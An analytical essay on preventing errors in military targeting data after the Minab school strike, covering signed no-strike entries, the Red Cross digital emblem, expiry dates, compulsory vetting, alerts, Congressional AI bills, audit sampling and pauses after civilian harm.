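One defence is for the source of an entry to sign it cryptographically. A hospital's operator would write down the location, function and date, and a program would use the operator's secret key to compute a signature from that text. Anyone with the matching public key could then confirm that the entry was signed with the operator's key and that nobody had since changed it, even by one digit of the coordinates.

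A signature would therefore expose a submission forged in a hospital's name or an entry later altered by a hacker, but not a lie by the key's legitimate owner. A correctly signed entry can also go out of date. Signing burdens the organisations least able to manage it. A clinic under bombardment may lose the laptop that holds its key, and somebody must then cancel the key before an enemy uses it. A hospital would keep its legal protection even if its entry were unsigned or it were not listed at all.

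The most developed scheme of this kind is the Red Cross's digital emblem. According to the ICRC, it would mark digital assets, such as a hospital's servers, as legally protected, so that hackers working for a warring party would recognize their status. Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* reported that the ICRC presented a prototype, developed with ETH Zurich, in July 2026. Testing will take several more years, nobody yet knows the cost, and states would have to add the emblem to the law by amending an annex to Additional Protocol I or negotiating a new protocol.

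Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Emblems*, a draft for the body that sets internet standards, explain what the emblem needs in order to work between enemies:

1. An attacker must be able to confirm that the emblem is genuine, or he will assume that his target is faking protection.
2. He must be able to check it without the target noticing, or the check would warn the target of an attack.
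3. The issuer must have authorisation from a state or another competent authority, with no single central body in control.
4. The issuer must be able to remove the emblem so completely that nobody can tell it was ever there, because displaying it may attract attacks.

The first and third would suit a signed no-strike entry well. The second is easier for a list than for a server, because an army can check its own copy in private. The fourth could help a hidden hospital like those in Syria, but only before its location has reached the enemy, because coordinates cannot be withdrawn once an army has copied them.

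The emblem would need changes before it could mark buildings as well as servers. The current draft requires it to identify what it marks by an internet domain name, which a primary school may not have. A version for buildings would have to tie the signature to an outline on the map and to an expiry date. The expiry date would help prevent stale records by requiring fresh confirmation, but a school whose staff had fled might lose its entry when it needed protection. It would be safer to keep expired entries on the list and have each expiry prompt a check.

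### Logs, second sources and delays

A change log records who altered an entry, when, and on what evidence. It takes few resources to keep, and is most useful when a program checks it for unusual activity, such as one user changing the entries for twenty schools in a night. Without such checks, it mainly helps investigators after a strike. The log needs to be stored where the database's own administrators cannot edit it, since an intruder who gained their access could otherwise erase the evidence. Keeping a permanent log also conflicts with the wish to remove an emblem without trace. An army can keep one for its own list, but aid organisations have reason to fear a permanent shared record of hospitals that later concealed their locations.

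Requiring two independent sources makes forgery harder, but it takes more time, and a new clinic may have only one source. The requirement should therefore apply to removing protection or adding a target, but not to listing a protected site. Some false clinics would then remain on the list until an analyst checked them.

A delay before protection ends would give people time to object. If a request to remove a school from the database waited for 48 hours, the analyst who first listed it could check the evidence, and a single stolen password would no longer be enough to remove it. The delay could also help fighters who really had moved into the school. The existing US exception for troops under fire from a protected site could apply, so the delay would mostly affect planned strikes. But an insider who wanted a school bombed would then try to make the request look urgent, so the officer who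 grants the exception would need a source of information that the insider does not control.

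## Repairs and proposals for auditing targeting data since the Minab strike

The US military changed its targeting software and procedures in 2026 without publishing its investigation of the Minab strike. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a summary of Bloomberg's report that September, Palantir altered the Maven Smart System in dozens of ways, working with US Central Command and the Pentagon office in charge of Maven. The updated software can reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. Central Command also uses more open-source information about civilian activity near targets and has tightened the steps for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

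Officials concede that Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases by itself. This restriction is probably sensible, since a program that could edit them might also mislabel a clinic as a depot. But if Maven flags the railway shed from the earlier example as a likely clinic, and an officer drops it from that day's targets, the target database will still list a depot. Staff at another command could select the shed again a year later. To prevent this, somebody has to turn the flag into a change request, and the responsible office has to act on it. It is unclear whether Maven now sends such requests automatically.

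The changes also leave some doubt about who should check the data. Erfan, who also relays Bloomberg's reporting, writes that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag the outdated intelligence on Minab before the strike. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". The staff may have relied on a check that the company did not think it had promised. Reviewers of the Belgrade target in 1999 made a similar mistake when each assumed that someone else had verified the address. Palantir has since added a function to "re-review underlying intelligence" for reasons to disqualify a target, but the military still needs to name the officer who must act on the result.

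Just Security has argued that the Pentagon underfunds and gives low priority to AI that could protect civilians or help forces obey the law. The new functions partly address this criticism. By November, Palantir was emphasising civilian protection as it faced a divided Washington, according to Time's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). Neither the company nor the Pentagon appears to have published a test showing how many outdated records the new version catches or how many correct ones it wrongly flags.

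### Expiry dates that block a target

Before the war, commanders could bypass the warnings on Iranian records because the software did not block them. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's finding that the warnings were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform, the software staff use to build targets. A stricter design would give each record an expiry date, based on when someone last confirmed the site's function. After that date, the platform would not send the target for approval until an analyst had vetted it again. A commander with an urgent need could override the block, but would have to sign for the override and give a reason.

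The platform would also have to make it hard to renew a record without checking it. Reviewers reportedly looked at the Minab site several times without correcting its entry, and an analyst with a thousand expiring records might be tempted to renew them all at once. The platform could refuse a renewal unless the analyst attached a recent image and a source other than the record itself.

The amount of work depends on how many records the rule covers. Suppose there are 300,000 potential targets in Iran, in line with the "hundreds of thousands" a former DIA analyst alleged, and each check takes an hour. Checking them all every three years would take 100,000 hours a year, or about 56 full-time analysts for one country. If the rule covered only 3,000 sites in a war plan, the checks would take 1,000 hours a year, or just over half of one analyst's time. Planners would then have to check any site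 they added later, and a hurried command would most want an exemption from those checks.

Many records may have expired by the day a war starts, and commanders will object that checking them would cause delay. They could use the override for urgent targets, such as a missile launcher that is about to fire. A strike on a building that has stood for ten years can usually wait for a check, and the United States chose the date of its attack on Iran. Maven also saves time that commanders could spend on checking. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that the United States selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times as many as staff could process before they had Maven. If the software saves several hours on each target, the process would still be faster than it used to be after adding a one-hour check.

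### Compulsory vetting and the shortage of analysts

Target vetting is optional under US doctrine. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a former senior intelligence official who told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before attacking Iran, but it is unclear whether it asked for formal vetting. Making vetting compulsory would require what this official considered normal practice.

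The existing doctrine warns that vetting every target would strain the intelligence agencies. A narrower rule could trigger vetting based on facts in the target's record, without waiting for a commander to suspect a problem. It could, for example, require vetting before any planned strike on a fixed building whose function nobody had confirmed from a new source in the past year. The Minab school would probably have met that condition, whether it was labelled "factory" or "naval base". The rule would also have to make the result binding, at least until a more senior officer had reviewed it, because commanders are currently allowed to strike a target that fails vetting.

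Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) proposed a different safeguard, that the military should not base targeting decisions solely on automated or AI-generated recommendations. This is a reasonable minimum, but it probably would not have prevented the strike on the school. People approved the target, by most accounts, and the error was in a database that both they and the software used. A rule requiring human approval therefore also needs to specify what the person must check.

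Finding people to do the checking may be the hardest part. Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But he also called targeting a moribund career field that had declined during two decades of counterterrorism, and said that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. Civilian-protection staff are even scarcer. Erfan writes that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and that no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. A bill by Senator Mark Kelly would require the Pentagon to keep a headquarters office for civilian harm, though such an office could still have very few staff.

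If the military cannot hire enough analysts, it could limit the number of targets. If vetting a target takes an hour, 25 analysts working eight-hour shifts could vet 200 a day. A commander who wanted to strike 1,000 targets on the first day would need 125 analysts or would have to start vetting five days earlier. Just Security notes that the bills before Congress do not address the pace of AI-assisted operations and that the US military tends to resist limits on it. The military may accept a limit tied to the number of analysts more readily than a fixed daily maximum, since the command could raise it by assigning more analysts.

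### One place for analysts to record doubts

The analyst who apparently noticed the Minab school in 2019 recorded the change in a tool that was not linked to the target database. The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases have never had such a link, and that some targeting experts hope linking the systems will reduce errors.

A single channel for doubts could work as follows:

1. An analyst marks a location on the map and writes what seems wrong.
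2. The platform shows the doubt to anyone who opens a target whose outline includes that location, whatever the target's name or number.
3. The office responsible for the record has a fixed time to investigate and reply.
4. The target stays on hold until the office replies or a senior officer lifts the hold in writing.

The same procedure might have helped in 1999, when a CIA officer who doubted the location of the Belgrade target had to telephone people without being sure they were in charge. Senator Kaine's questions to Hegseth suggest that Congress does not know whether analysts have a formal procedure for reporting doubts.

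Connecting old systems is expensive, as the estimate for adapting targeting systems to MARS showed. A notice with only a location, a date and a contact would be much simpler to share than the full contents of two databases. It would also make secrecy less of an obstacle. An analyst may have learned about a school from an informant whom most targeting staff must not know about, but could still write "use of this building in doubt" in the notice and leave out the reason.

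A senior officer could lift a hold, which mostly addresses the objection some commanders would raise that holds let any analyst veto a target. The officer would need to read the doubt first for this safeguard to work. A disgruntled analyst could still flood the system with false doubts, but the platform would record who entered them.

### Comparison with public maps

Another suggestion in the Los Angeles Times report, as The Decoder describes it, is to compare target data automatically with services such as Google Maps and send any anomaly to a person for review. The easiest version would compare words. If the target database lists a naval facility and a map shows a primary school inside the same outline, a program could detect the conflict without analyzing images. Comparing images is harder, but it could find an unlabelled school, such as the one in Minab whose play area appeared on Google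 Earth from 2017.

If the software made the comparison by looking up each planned target on a company's website, the company, or a spy with access to its servers, could work out the target list from the searches. To avoid this, the military would have to download maps and images of whole countries in advance and run the comparison on its own network. It would also have to replace the copies often, because a map downloaded in 2019 would not show a clinic that opened in 2020.

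Public maps are less complete in some countries than others, so a missing label should never count as evidence that a building is military.

### Alerts that people learn to dismiss

Most of these repairs work by warning somebody, and officers may stop reading the warnings. The program in the earlier example flagged 80% of wrong records and 5% of correct ones, and slightly more than half of its flags were right. If analysts then clean up the database until only 1% of the records are wrong, the same program will flag 80 wrong records and 495 correct ones in every 10,000. About six flags in seven will be false, and an officer who dismisses them all unread will usually be right. Better data makes the remaining warnings easier to ignore, unless the program also becomes more accurate.

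Experiments give some support to this worry. The West Point cadets often rejected correct advice, although they had not first experienced weeks of false alarms. The warnings before the Minab strike were also weak because they apparently concerned only the age of the data.

A more specific alert would be rarer and harder to ignore. An alert that says "this record is seven years old" may apply to thousands of targets, but one that says "this naval building has a playground and a school's name on the map" would apply to very few. The platform could also require a written reason for each dismissal and send the serious ones to a second officer. A supervisor could then see if one officer was dismissing nearly every alert within a few seconds.

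Some airport X-ray machines occasionally insert the image of a fake weapon into the scan of a real bag to test whether the screener notices. The military could test officers in a similar way. Instructors could put fictitious errors among the records that officers use in exercises and measure how many they catch. They would have to keep these records well away from the live system, where a false record of a barracks might lead to a missile strike.

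A hold is harder to dismiss than an alert because the officer cannot continue without resolving it. But a command with a thousand holds just before a war would face pressure to lift them all at once, so holds must be specific enough to keep their number small.

### Logs, and what Congress has proposed

A log of the data and AI output behind each strike would help settle disputes that now depend on anonymous officials. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target. It also quotes David Petraeus, a retired US general, as saying he believes a human made the final decision. Both accounts could be true, in which case it would matter a great deal whether the human had studied the recommendation or accepted it along with several hundred others.

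For each target, the log should include

- the exact version of the record that the officer saw, with its source and the date of its last check;
- every image, score, summary and recommendation that the software displayed, and the version of the software;
- each alert, who dismissed it and why;
- how long each reviewer had the target open.

Storing the log would cost very little. If it took 100 megabytes for each target, 5,000 targets would need 500 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Officers might write less candidly if they expected a prosecutor to read their comments, but software can still automatically record which images they opened.

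Just Security compares military AI bills that several senators introduced in May and June 2026. Kelly's bill would require the military to keep records related to targeting decisions. Kirsten Gillibrand's would require documentation and audits for AI with high-consequence uses, and would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to a person for additional review. Adam Schiff's would name an accountable commander for each engagement or class of engagements and create a repository of reports on incidents and system failures. It would also require the military to test its systems in realistic surroundings with civilians present, which could show whether a program recognises schools as well as tanks.

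Some of these ideas reached the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee sent its version to the full Senate in June by 18 votes to 9. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) explains that the committee largely followed language from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Section 1647 covers AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons. It would require training in how to question or override the software's output, testing in realistic conditions, and a repository of failures. Section 1653 calls for regulations that keep a clear, accountable chain of command for any use of force.

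The House version is less detailed but comes closer to addressing the data problem in one respect. Its section 1524 would have the Pentagon update its policy on autonomous weapons to cover AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, with rules on auditability and traceability. If the Pentagon applied traceability to the facts a system displays, officers could see where the label "depot" came from and how old it was. Section 1502 would create a programme for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems.

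Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill, but the Senate's had cleared only the committee. The chambers still had to agree on a common text, so any of these sections could be changed or dropped.

An office that collected only AI failures might leave the Minab strike out of its repository, because the software arguably worked as designed if Maven correctly displayed a wrong entry from DIA. Just Security similarly criticizes the monitoring rules in most of the bills for concentrating on technical failures, and says few require reports of civilian harm or of excessive trust in software. The bills also give little guidance on what a log must contain, and none of them, as Just Security describes them, sets a maximum age for a target record. Congress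 could cover the Minab case by requiring an incident report whenever a strike hits a protected site, whether the fault lay with the software, the database or the people.

### How many records to check

Logs help investigators after a strike, but an audit could estimate the database's error rate beforehand. An auditor independent of DIA and the commands would select a random sample of records, check each one against other sources, and count the errors. The Government Accountability Office, which has already examined the database's replacement, could do this.

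A clean result is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose the auditor checks *n* records from a large database and finds no errors. If the true share of wrong records is *p*, the chance of such a result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* for which this chance is still at least 5% is the upper limit at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

If a check of 300 records finds no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 30 bad records among 3,000 targets. Lowering that limit to 0.1%, or three bad records, takes about 3,000 error-free checks.

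| Records checked | Errors found | Upper limit on the share of wrong records | Bad records this allows among 3,000 targets | Work at one hour per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 5.8% | 174 | 1.25 analyst-weeks |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 30 | 7.5 analyst-weeks |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% | 77 | 7.5 analyst-weeks |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.3% | 9 | 25 analyst-weeks |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 3 | 75 analyst-weeks |

The formula assumes that the database is much larger than the sample. For a list of only 3,000 targets, about 1,580 clean checks would rule out four or more bad records with the same confidence. That is more than half the list, so a commander who wants this much assurance might as well have every target checked.

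A small sample can reveal that a database has many errors, but it is weaker evidence that a database is accurate. In the earlier example, 6.8% of the seven-year-old records were wrong, so a sample of 50 would contain at least one error about 97% of the time. One auditor could have checked 50 of the Iranian targets in little more than a week, and finding several errors would have been a good reason to postpone strikes on the rest of the old targets.

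The limits in the table also assume that the auditor recognises every error. If the auditor misses one wrong record in five, a clean sample of 300 allows an error rate of up to about 1.25% instead of 1%. An auditor who only rereads the entries will find almost nothing wrong, however large the sample.

In a plain random sample, most of the records checked are probably correct. It makes more sense to check old records and sites beside military bases more often. The Minab school was in both groups. Old records have had more time to become inaccurate. An army is most likely to give up buildings or land beside its bases, and that is also where an outdated outline is most likely to include a school or a clinic.

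Suppose, using invented figures, that a database has 100,000 records, of which 10,000 are old or describe sites beside a military base. Errors affect 5% of this high-risk group and 0.1% of the other records. A simple random sample of 300 would include about 30 high-risk records and find fewer than two errors on average. A sample of 200 high-risk records and 100 others would find about ten. The auditor could report those errors to DIA for correction and study how they arose.

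Ten errors in 300 records, or 3.3%, would overstate the error rate of the whole database, because the auditor deliberately favored risky records. Weighting each group by its share of the database gives an overall estimate of 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 0.59%. The auditor should also keep checking some ordinary records, since nobody can be sure in advance which groups are risky.

Sampling records from the no-strike list cannot reveal protected sites that have no record. To find those, the auditor would have to choose buildings at random on a recent image, identify them, and look them up in the list. This takes longer than checking entries, but it is the only one of these audits that would measure how many schools and clinics are missing.

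Even a very good sampling result would not clear any individual target. At an error rate of 0.1%, a list of 3,000 buildings would still include about three wrong ones, and the strike on one wrong building in Minab killed more than 150 people. Commanders can use sampling to judge whether a list is fit to use, but it cannot replace vetting the sites on it.

### A required pause after grave harm

In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Hudson asks Congress to require three things after credible evidence of grave civilian harm: a temporary suspension of the AI system in comparable missions, an independent review of the data and the approval process, and a public explanation of the system's role. He borrows the idea from software engineers, who sometimes set an "error budget", an agreed limit on a service's failures. If failures exceed it, they stop releasing new versions until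 they have understood and fixed the problem. Hudson admits that war is not software, and nobody would want to agree on an acceptable number of bombed schools, so his rule would apply after a single grave incident.

The ICRC made a similar recommendation in its submission to the UN secretary-general, whom the General Assembly had asked in December 2024 to gather views on military AI. According to Hudson's summary, the ICRC recommended reviewing operations afterwards, and retesting or suspending an AI system when doubts arise about its reliability, safety or compliance with the law. The advice does not bind states. A poor result from a sample of records would also be a reason for doubt, so retesting or suspension would not have to wait for a massacre.

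A pause would need a trigger that can take effect before an investigation is finished. The military had still not published its inquiry into Minab nine months after the strike, but some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to Erfan's account of the Bloomberg report. If that is right, commanders could have ordered a pause on the second day of the war, before attacking most of the more than 13,000 targets the White House eventually counted.

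Commanders may object that an enemy could stage an atrocity to halt a campaign. The trigger for a pause could therefore be the military's own evidence that one of its weapons had hit a protected site. Satellite images and launch records can often establish this quickly. A short pause, limited to certain targets, would also give the enemy less to gain.

Another difficulty with Hudson's version is that if only the software stops, staff may go on choosing targets by hand from the same outdated database, with fewer automatic comparisons to help them. After Minab, a pause on planned strikes against fixed buildings with old records, whether or not Maven was used, would have addressed the reported cause more directly. Strikes on missile launchers could have continued. Reviewers could then have decided whether the software had contributed and needed its own suspension.

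### Publishing the findings

Human Rights Watch asked the United States in March to publish its findings on Minab, discipline or prosecute those responsible, and carry out reforms. It also called for a congressional hearing on how the military distinguishes civilians from combatants and what part AI plays in choosing targets. The usual argument against publication is that it might show an enemy how the military finds and selects targets.

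The United States has taken the risk of disclosing targeting errors before. In July 1999, less than three months after the Belgrade bombing, the CIA director explained the agency's mistakes to Congress in detail. In 2016 the military released a redacted but detailed report on Kunduz. No public evidence shows that either disclosure damaged later operations.

Some details should stay secret. If the Pentagon published a list of the wrong entries in its target database, an enemy could move weapons into buildings the United States still believed to be clinics. Summary figures would reveal much less. A report could give the number of records an auditor sampled, how many were wrong, their average age, and how often commanders overrode an expired record or dismissed an alert. If Central Command released those figures for the target lists of February 2026 and for those it drew up after the changes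 to Maven, outsiders could judge whether the data had improved.
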